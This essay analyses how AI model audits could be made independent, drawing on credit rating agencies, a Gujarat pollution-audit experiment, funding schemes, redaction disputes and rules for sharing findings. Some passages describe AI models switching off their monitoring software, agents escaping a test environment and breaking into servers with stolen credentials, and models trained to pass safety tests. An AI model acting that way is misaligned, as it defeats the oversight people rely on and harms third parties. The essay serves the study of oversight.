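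Eric Kolchinsky, who ran the Moody's team for one kind of CDO, told the official inquiry into the crisis that bankers could easily take a rejected deal to another agency. He had managed to refuse only one deal, which was especially questionable, and the banker got two AAA ratings for it anyway.

Competition had thus removed the difference that would have made a second agency's rating useful. Two AI auditors with different staff and methods could converge in the same way if each could predict the other's report and both wanted the developer's next contract. A government that checked only their methods would overestimate their independence.

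#### When competition helps

More raters do not always mean worse ratings. Griffin and colleagues cite studies of Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors. One study found that its ratings were better than those of agencies paid by issuers. Another found that competition from Egan-Jones improved S&P's ratings, especially for companies that are hard to assess from outside.

Becker and Milbourn mention a similar finding for analysts who forecast companies' earnings. Investment institutions pay these analysts indirectly, and many of their forecasts soon turn out right or wrong. In both cases the raters competed for customers who wanted accurate information. Adding more AI auditors could likewise have either effect, depending on whom the auditors work for.

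### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that a government can change auditors' behaviour comes from a randomised experiment in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996 the state has required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures emissions and reports to the plant and the regulator.

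The system had strict rules on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports.

Plants in the experiment's control group paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

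The researchers and the regulator chose 473 plants in two industrial regions and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system. The table lists the system's four parts and what each would require in AI.

| Part of the reform | In Gujarat | For AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random | Enough qualified auditors with no ties to the developer |
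| Payment | A central pool paid 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work | A source of money that no single developer controls |
| Repeat checks | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, usually within about 10 days | A second tester with access to the same version of the model |
| Pay for accuracy (second year only) | The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000 | A measure of accuracy that does not punish unusual findings |

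Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. These false reports were 80% less common under the new system. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, reduced it most.

Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. These firms reported more truthfully under the new system, so the reform did not work simply by replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

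The experiment tested all the parts together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant can secretly pay an assigned auditor for a good report if nobody repeats the measurements. If plants can still choose their auditors, repeat measurements give auditors only a weak incentive to report accurately, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work.

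#### What AI could copy

Random assignment and central payment could carry over to AI almost unchanged if the law required developers to accept the auditor assigned to them. But Gujarat had dozens of audit firms. If AI had only five qualified auditors, and two were ruled out because they had recently employed a developer's staff, only three would be left to draw from. Auditors also specialise, so a random draw might send a firm that studies deception to test whether a model helps with biological weapons. A core could avoid this by drawing at random among auditors with the right skills.

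Repeat checks could carry over too, but a 20% sample would be too small. If six developers each had one audit a year and each audit had a 20% chance of a repeat check, about one year in four would have no repeat checks. With so few audits, a core could repeat part of every one. It would also have to keep a fixed copy of each model, because a developer may change the public version before the second tester arrives.

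In Gujarat, the colleges that repeated the auditors' measurements never audited these plants themselves, so they were not competing with the auditors they checked. A public institute could check AI auditors in the same way, since it does not compete with them for clients.

Pay for accuracy would be the hardest part to copy. Two teams that measure the same chimney with the same equipment should get nearly the same number, and Gujarat rewarded auditors whose readings matched the colleges' readings. No such number exists for most flaws in an AI model. An auditor that found a flaw the second tester had missed would look inaccurate under this rule, so auditors would learn to use the second tester's methods. Their reports would become more truthful, but because their methods would be more alike, together they could find fewer flaws.

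A core could instead pay auditors for each flaw it confirmed. It could also send them a model with planted flaws, without telling them it was a test, and stop giving work to those that missed too many. Planting flaws tests skill and effort as well as honesty, but an auditor that recognised the test could work harder on it than on real models.

Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant that failed to submit an audit and cut off its water and electricity, a legal power that the White House accord lacks. Even so, only about 70% of the plants in the experiment submitted an audit each year, partly because some disputed that the rule applied to them.

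### When each auditor relies on the others

Assigning auditors and paying them centrally can stop them from competing for a developer's favour, but when several audit the same model, each may do less because it expects the others to find the flaws. Economists call this free-riding. Nature reserves have no equivalent, because frogs in one pond do not become scarcer by relying on the frogs in the next.

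Political scientists had long debated whether giving several government agencies the same task wastes money or protects against failure. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objected that earlier work took the agencies' actions as given. In Ting's model, a politician decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies may have different aims from the politician and choose their own policies or levels of effort, so adding an agency can change what the others do.

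Free-riding can cancel the benefit of extra auditors, as this example (not Ting's) shows. A thorough search costs an auditor $100,000 and has a 60% chance of finding a particular serious flaw. Finding the flaw is worth $300,000 to each auditor, whoever finds it, because the whole profession loses credibility if everyone misses it.

An auditor working alone will search, because a 60% chance of $300,000 is worth $180,000. But if another auditor is already searching, a second search raises the chance of discovery only from 60% to 84%. That increase is worth $72,000, which is less than the search costs.

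Five auditors who cannot coordinate do not know which of them will do the work. Let p be the chance that each one searches. The auditors have no reason to change what they do when a search is worth exactly what it costs:

$180,000 × (1 − 0.6p)⁴ = $100,000

The term in brackets is the chance that one other auditor misses the flaw, and its fourth power is the chance that all four others miss it. The solution is p ≈ 23%. Together, the five auditors then find the flaw 52% of the time, less often than one auditor working alone. If all five searched thoroughly, they would find it 99% of the time.

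The result depends on what the auditors gain from a discovery. If the core paid each auditor $200,000 for every confirmed flaw it reported, even if others had found it too, a search would be worth at least $120,000 to each auditor and all five would search. Auditors who want credit for their own discoveries may also need less encouragement than this example assumes. But a government that paid a flat fee, as Gujarat did in the first year, would have to check that the work was done. It could not tell how much all five auditors had missed by comparing five thin reports with one another.

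### Four ways to change who chooses and pays

#### A clearinghouse

On 28 September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from the industry and assign auditors to audits. The government would oversee the auditing firms directly. This proposal comes closest to what worked in Gujarat, because the developer would neither choose the auditor nor negotiate its fee.

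However, the fee would be voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could stay out unless customers, courts or the government gave it a reason to join. In Gujarat the regulator imposed the new system on the plants, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have volunteered.

A clearinghouse would also concentrate the risk of political pressure. An official who wanted to protect a favoured company would need to influence only the choice of auditor, rather than every auditor. A public lottery would make interference easier to detect, and publishing the list of auditors eligible for each draw would make it harder to exclude the strict ones.

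#### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that AI companies pay into a common fund that would select and pay the auditors. They cite the German inspection system known as TÜV as a precedent. It began after a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, when more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers.

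Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that this would be about $10–50 million for each leading company. Six companies paying $10 million each would raise $60 million, six times CAISI's current budget. The fund would move auditors to a different company after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference.

A pool prevents one company from punishing a strict auditor by withholding its fee. But if all the contributors disliked the findings, they could act together to reduce or stop their payments, and every auditor would lose income at once. The pool would then be like the shared funder in the earlier example, which removed most of the safety gained by having five auditors. Contributions required by law would be harder to withdraw.

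Koivula and Tlaie recognise that competitors who pool money may face antitrust problems, and propose that an independent non-profit run the fund. They also point out that auditors may have ties to a developer besides payment, such as shares from an earlier job there or hopes of working for it later. Neither a fund nor a clearinghouse removes these interests, so both would need rules on shareholdings and on how soon an auditor's staff could join a company they had assessed.

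#### Liability insurance

AI Frontiers published a proposal to require developers to carry liability insurance instead of letting them hire their own verifiers. An insurer that underestimates a model's risk charges too little to cover the claims. For example, if a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in insured damage, an insurer that charges $5 million a year loses $5 million a year on average. Insurers therefore have a financial reason to test models carefully or hire someone who will.

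Developers could still shop around for insurance. A developer that took the lowest of five quotes would tend to get the insurer that had underestimated the risk most, just as the best of five safety scores tends to be too high. But insurers bear the loss when they underestimate risk, so an experienced insurer would raise its price to allow for this.

The incentive weakens for the largest disasters. An insurer with $10 billion in capital can lose no more than that, so it has little financial reason to distinguish a $20 billion disaster from a $500 billion one. Koivula and Tlaie see a role for insurance but warn that the systemic and global risks of AI are much harder to insure than the local risks of cars. One flaw in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day.

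Insurance also covers only harm for which a court would hold the developer liable. An insurer would have no reason to look for a flaw that damaged national security, for example, if nobody could sue over it. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want clearer liability laws first. An insurer might also keep its findings to itself, because estimating risk better than its competitors gives it an advantage.

#### Licences and penalties

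A government could let developers choose their auditors and punish auditors who file false reports, for example by revoking their licences, as both congressional proposals would allow. This is the smallest change to the way audits usually work, and the government would not have to assign auditors to developers.

Gujarat's old system had all of this and still produced false reports in 29% of audits. Penalties do little to deter false reporting when nobody repeats the measurements, because auditors don't expect to be caught. The regulator also needs to be willing to impose penalties. If only four firms held licences, revoking one could leave some developers without an auditor, so an official might overlook serious failings to keep the system running.

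Stronger reforms of auditors' incentives are politically difficult. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the rule. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform enacted anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

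### The case for a competitive market

Supporters of licensed private verifiers accept that companies cannot grade their own work, but doubt that a government agency can do it well. According to AI Frontiers, which is critical of the idea, they argue that agencies understand advanced AI less well than its developers do, and that rules legislators fix in advance soon go out of date. They say private verifiers are closer to the technology, and that competition should push them to keep improving their tests and lower their prices.

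The non-profit Fathom has drafted model legislation along these lines. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a version in which companies would opt in to earn a trusted signal and clearer legal standing. The government that sets the standard, the company that builds the model and the verifier that tests it would be separate.

This separation prevents a verifier from lowering the official standard, but it may not prevent the verifier from being lenient about whether a model meets it. New York's garages could be lenient even though they did not set the emissions limits. Market pressure would deter leniency only if customers, courts or the government noticed it and the verifier's certificates then lost value.

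A certificate that reduces legal damages is valuable to a developer even if nobody else believes it, so a lenient verifier could keep its clients after the public had stopped trusting it. AI Frontiers reports that Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them from liability. A failed bill in California would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

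Supporters of competition have a stronger argument about innovation. A single institute with no rivals has less reason to replace an old test, and a clearinghouse that pays every auditor the same fee gives them no reason to invent a better one. The evidence on leniency also doesn't count against competition itself, since investor-paid ratings improved a competitor's ratings.

Auditors could therefore compete for work from a clearinghouse or an insurer, either of which would want to know about flaws, instead of from the developer. A clearinghouse might assign more audits to firms whose past reports contained more confirmed flaws, while still choosing at random which developer each firm would visit. An insurer could hire the firms whose assessments best predicted its losses.

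Such a market would need a fair way to compare auditors. Firms that test popular models for familiar flaws would build up confirmed findings quickly, while a firm that spent a year on a neglected danger might have none. A clearinghouse could set aside some of its budget for unusual subjects, but its officials would then have to judge which ones deserved it. Supporters of a market would rather not leave that kind of decision to the government.

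## Information: what auditors may see, share and publish

Choosing and paying auditors fairly achieves little if they cannot see a model's problems or tell anyone about them. The comparison with reserves fails again here, because a vole can cross to the next island unless water or distance stops it, while an auditor can share a finding about an AI model only if contracts, security rules and the developer allow it.

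The developer also knows more than any auditor. It trained the model, may have used it for months, and may have stronger models that no outsider has seen. If it learns which tests an auditor will run, it can train the model to pass them. Ecologists, by contrast, can publish their survey methods without changing the ponds they study.

Suppose an auditor discovers that an unreleased model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. This finding has to get through six steps before it makes anyone safer, and it can stop at any of them:

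1. The developer gives the auditor access to the model.
2. The auditor runs a test that reveals the behaviour.
3. The auditor writes a report.
4. The developer decides what to remove from the report.
5. The core, if there is one, receives the finding.
6. The developer fixes the model, or an official restricts it.

### Access, and control of the test

Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments use only public information and products. Such assessments could not catch this flaw before release. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR access comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment, a workspace and use of internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the evaluators to examiners who work permanently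 inside large banks.

Evaluators in this position can follow a model through its training and question the people who build it. They might see the monitoring problem while engineers were still arguing about its cause. But Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish. If the best expert on monitoring worked for one of them, the finding could stop at the first step. No general rule guarantees evaluators a minimum level of access or right to publish. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic's September announcement of a similar partnership, acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

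Anthropic wants evaluators who own no shares in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. The second condition is hard to meet in full when the evaluators work on the company's machines. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, offer a way to describe this kind of dependence. Their framework, PAAI, is named after its four dimensions:

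- **Power** is control over the evaluation. It includes design authority (who decides what to test and how) and infrastructure authority (who controls the computers, data, money and model access).
- **Access** covers the terms on which evaluators can use these resources, such as time limits and rules on publication.
- **Adequacy** means that the resources are good enough for the purpose, and that the test suits the place where people will use the model.
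- **Independence** is the evaluators' ability to choose what to test, publish the results and continue with later models without anyone else's approval.

The researchers applied the framework to 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Evaluators who designed a test but did not control the infrastructure had at most partial independence. The paper calls this position "dependent innovation". In "extractive collaboration", evaluators supply data or labour for a test that others control. The projects that came closest to independence controlled the design and at least part of the infrastructure, but lacked the resources to expand or continue.

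Poverty might explain this pattern, so the researchers also examined three joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes, whose ten members are mostly from rich countries. They found a similar division of work. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record that Kenya's institute ran any of the models.

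Twelve projects are a small sample, and the published documents the researchers relied on may leave out some of the work. Still, the joint tests are about the closest thing in AI to a set of linked habitat patches, and the members that ran the models kept control.

Adan and colleagues did not assess METR. By their definitions, though, METR's staff at Anthropic seem to have design authority while Anthropic controls their access to models, which would put them nearer to dependent innovation than to full independence. A public core could create the same dependence if it owned the only secure building and computers. Auditors would then contribute tasks to tests that the core controlled, and would miss the problems that the core missed.

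### What the developer can remove

The auditor has now seen the model switch off its monitor, and wants to publish. A year ago, OpenAI's contracts could have prevented publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract clauses that required assessors to get written approval before publishing. The clauses also treated an unreleased model's outputs, and anything an assessor discovered by using it, as confidential. Two auditors testing the same unreleased model would therefore have needed OpenAI's permission to share their findings with each other.

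OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it approved critical work by several assessors. But when an auditor published nothing, readers could not tell whether it had found nothing or had not received permission to publish.

The 2026 terms are looser. Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require redactions. OpenAI set out its terms for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

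Both companies have therefore given up the power to suppress a whole report from these auditors, but they can still remove the parts that would let a reader check it. OpenAI's agreed scopes add another limit, because an auditor engaged to study cyber attacks might have no right to investigate a monitoring problem it noticed by chance.

Three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much a company can remove from a report even without a veto. METR was studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

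METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This protects readers, who at least know that information is missing. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which includes nearly everything an embedded auditor learns.

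Results like these are avoidable. Earlier in the year METR had assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the models' unedited written reasoning. METR stated in its report that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

An outside reader of confidential documents can also correct an impression left by the public version. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

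The public sentence matched the company's best estimate but left out how uncertain that estimate was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. It also judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

#### Is a trusted verdict enough?

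Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious users and some, such as how much computing power it uses, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can read this information and give the public their reasoned conclusions. Listed companies have long handled their accounts this way, showing shareholders the accountant's opinion but not every invoice.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that AI is ready for this. Accountants apply settled rules, so a second accountant with the same invoices should reach about the same result. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report their models' scores on tests for this, but it is hard to know whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. While the methods are still in dispute, other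 researchers need the evidence to improve them.

Cotra's argument is strongest for evidence that would help neither attackers nor competitors. For other evidence, Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to a regulator. A core institute that received the full reports could check whether the redactions hid anything that would change the conclusion, but it could not replace the many outside researchers who might have noticed a mistake in the method had they seen the full report.

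### When employees talk to auditors

Auditors may not find the monitoring problem through documents and tests alone, and may need an engineer to mention it. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed that this can cause conflict even when the company has invited the auditor in.

In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. It brought in METR to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. OpenAI later fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who made the dismissals public in a letter on 8 October.

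Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak said the reason given for the firing was how Korbak had communicated with METR. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. The letter states that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

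OpenAI gives a different account. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes its statement that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not specify what the three had shared or which policies they had broken.

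Neither side has published enough for outsiders to decide between the two accounts. The accounts may not contradict each other on the facts, since a researcher could break a confidentiality policy by giving an auditor useful information. The open questions are whether OpenAI's rules allowed the researchers to share what they told METR, and whether those rules were clear beforehand.

The effect on other staff does not depend on the answer. The three researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement. An engineer who is unsure what the policy permits now has a reason to tell an auditor less. Developers could reduce this uncertainty with a written list of what employees may discuss with auditors, and a law could protect employees who kept to it. Without such protection, even an auditor who works in the developer's office might learn little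 from the staff there.

### From a report to a repair

When an auditor's report is published without the exact prompts, no federal law currently requires the auditor to send the full version to a core government institute. METR belongs to a NIST consortium, works with the British institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, but these partnerships are not the same as a duty to report. The FRONTIER Act would create that duty for licensed auditors. Until it or a similar bill becomes law, whether the full finding reaches a core institute usually depends on the developer.

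The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Harvard research centre in November 2026, is a study of whether developers act on such findings. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. They then narrowed down the findings in stages:

| Stage | Number |
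|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a safety hazard by developers' own published standards | 211 |
| Those that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant risks without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

Only 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%, had a response that the researchers could count. They counted a response only if the company documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The researchers also found that governments had made some use of 40 of the 211 adverse findings in policy, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

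The study measures public evidence of repairs, so a developer that fixes a weakness quietly, or announces the fix without crediting the auditor, counts as not having responded. Developers have decent reasons to say little, since a detailed announcement can show attackers where to look. If they had quietly fixed half of the 154 cases counted as having no response, the true share of repairs would be 57%, and if they had quietly fixed none, it would be 14%. Nobody outside the companies can tell which figure is closer to the truth. This is itself a failure of oversight, because an auditor cannot check a repair that the company never describes.

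METR (2026) documented in unusual detail how Anthropic responded to a review of its February 2026 risk report. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found that the report did not adequately support this. For example, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey counted a missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and published its original review alongside an updated one that covered the anticipated changes, so readers could compare the two. However, changing a model is more expensive than correcting a document, as in this case.

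These later steps affect how much a government should spend on coverage. In an earlier example, five independent auditors found 76% of a model's serious flaws. Suppose half of those findings reach someone who can act on them, and half of these lead to a repair. The developer then repairs only 19% of the flaws. Doubling the number of auditors raises coverage to 94% but repairs to only about 24%. Keeping five auditors and requiring the developer to repair everything that reaches it raises repairs to 38%.

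Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal rules for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. A core could enforce a simple version of these rules by giving the developer a deadline to fix each confirmed flaw or explain why it will not, then sending an auditor back to check.

### Can auditors share too much?

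Findings often aren't passed on, which is a reason for auditors to share more, but sharing as much as possible may carry risks. In ecology, links between habitat patches can spread fires and make populations crash together. Philosophers of science have found a possible similar risk in links between researchers.

Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) models scientists who choose between two methods. They know how often the old method works, but not that the new one is slightly better. In each round, every scientist uses whichever method looks better to them, sees the results of some others, and updates their opinion. If a run of bad luck persuades all of them that the new method is worse, they stop using it, and nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake.

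Zollman found that scientists who all saw one another's results reached agreement faster but were more often wrong. When each scientist saw only two neighbours' results, an unlucky run of data was less likely to convince everyone at once, so someone was more likely to keep testing the better method.

Zollman's later work used the history of stomach ulcers as an example. A 1954 study of stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria, and most doctors abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and won a Nobel Prize for showing it was right.

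An invented example shows how the mechanism works. An old test detects a planted flaw half the time. A new test detects it 60% of the time, but five auditors know only that the figure is either 60% or 40%, and each thinks there is a 55% chance that it is 60%. Each auditor runs one trial per round.

The odds that the new test is better start at 55 to 45, or about 1.22. Each detection multiplies them by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each miss divides them by 1.5. Once an auditor has seen more misses than detections, the odds fall below 1 and the auditor goes back to the old test.

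If the five share every result, they all give up after the first round whenever at least three of the five trials miss, which happens 32% of the time. Including later rounds, the chance that they all eventually give up is about 46%. If they share nothing, each auditor has a two in three chance of eventually giving up, but the chance that all five do is (2/3)^5, or about 13%.

An auditor working alone, though, has a 33% chance of ending up with the better test, compared with 54% under full sharing. Working separately keeps the better test in use somewhere, but the other auditors benefit only if they hear about it later.

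*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, 2017) tests how far Zollman's result holds by varying the settings of his model. Less communication helped only in a narrow range of cases where learning is hard because the group is small, each round produces little data, and the two methods are nearly equal. Outside that range, full sharing is about as reliable and reaches the answer sooner.

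The same is true in the example with auditors. If each auditor runs 100 trials per round instead of one, the chance that five who share everything will wrongly give up is below one in 100,000, so keeping them apart has almost no benefit.

AI auditors meet some of these conditions, since there are few of them and they test few models. Whether their methods are nearly equal depends on the subject. Raising the token limit had a large and obvious effect on the British institute's cyber tests, so auditors should have told one another about it immediately. But when auditors test whether a model is hiding its intentions, they seldom learn which test was right, so some separation between teams may be worth the delay.

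The model is also about choosing methods, so it gives no reason to withhold a confirmed flaw. Once an auditor has shown that a prompt makes an AI system switch off its monitor, any colleague can try the prompt, and the flaw remains even if other auditors' tests happen to miss it. A shared report that a method found nothing, however, can mislead a whole field.

### What a core should pool

The first argument for pooling findings is that auditors who work separately waste effort finding the same flaws. In the earlier example, five independent auditors find 25 flaws each but only 76 different ones between them, so about 49 of their 125 reports repeat something another auditor found.

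Some of that repetition is useful. If the auditors did not confer, it helps the core confirm findings and estimate how many flaws everyone has missed. This suggests that the core should let auditors work separately on a new model, collect their lists, and only then show each auditor what the others found. Their findings on that model would still be independent, and they would avoid repeating the same work on the next one.

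Auditors also benefit from sharing methods. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic, after exchanging tests with OpenAI, concluded that such tests work better when organisations share what they learn. But if all auditors adopt the best-known design, they will share its weaknesses. A core could circulate descriptions of methods while paying some auditors to try different ones.

Leaks are the main argument against sharing. METR (2026) described two attacks on its systems. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

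More auditors give attackers more targets. If each of ten auditors has an independent 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. A single institute with the same 2% risk would leak less often, but one leak may expose every developer's secrets. The same is true of a core that stores all the auditors' reports. The core could keep only what it needs to compare findings and leave model files and trade secrets with the developer.

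A leaked test does a different kind of harm, because the developer can train on it, even by accident. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 10% of questions of a certain kind. The developer has seen half of an auditor's questions, and training has cut the rate on those to 1%. The auditor measures 5.5% overall and so underestimates the rate on new questions, which is still 10%, by almost half. An auditor who knows which half leaked can detect the problem by comparing the two halves. Auditors should therefore keep some questions secret from everyone, including one another.

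Different kinds of information need different rules. The following scheme is one way to balance these dangers:

| Information | Who should receive it | When | Danger it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | The core, all auditors and other developers | At once, without details that attackers could copy | The same accident at another company |
| Raw findings, with evidence | The core and the developer | At once | Suppressed reports and unchecked repairs |
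| Raw findings, for other auditors of the same model | Those with the necessary clearance | After they have filed their own lists | Repeated work, and false agreement |
| Descriptions of methods | All auditors | After each round of tests | Avoidable mistakes |
| Exact test questions | The auditor who wrote them, with a sealed copy for the core | After the auditor retires them | Training on the test |
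| Verdicts | The public | All together | Auditors who copy the first opinion |

Publishing verdicts at the same time matters because an auditor who knows that two others have called a model safe may hesitate to disagree. The two credit rating agencies matched each other's AAA ratings even though their assumptions differed. If they had filed sealed ratings, bankers could still have pressured each agency, but neither could have adjusted its rating to match the other's.

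The scheme would be hard to introduce under present contracts, because an auditor cannot send raw findings to the core if the developer has the right to remove them first. A law could require every contract to let auditors send the core unredacted reports, much as the FRONTIER Act would require licensed auditors to report directly to the government. In return, the core would have to keep the developer's secrets, and a developer with several rivals would want to know who at the core could read them.
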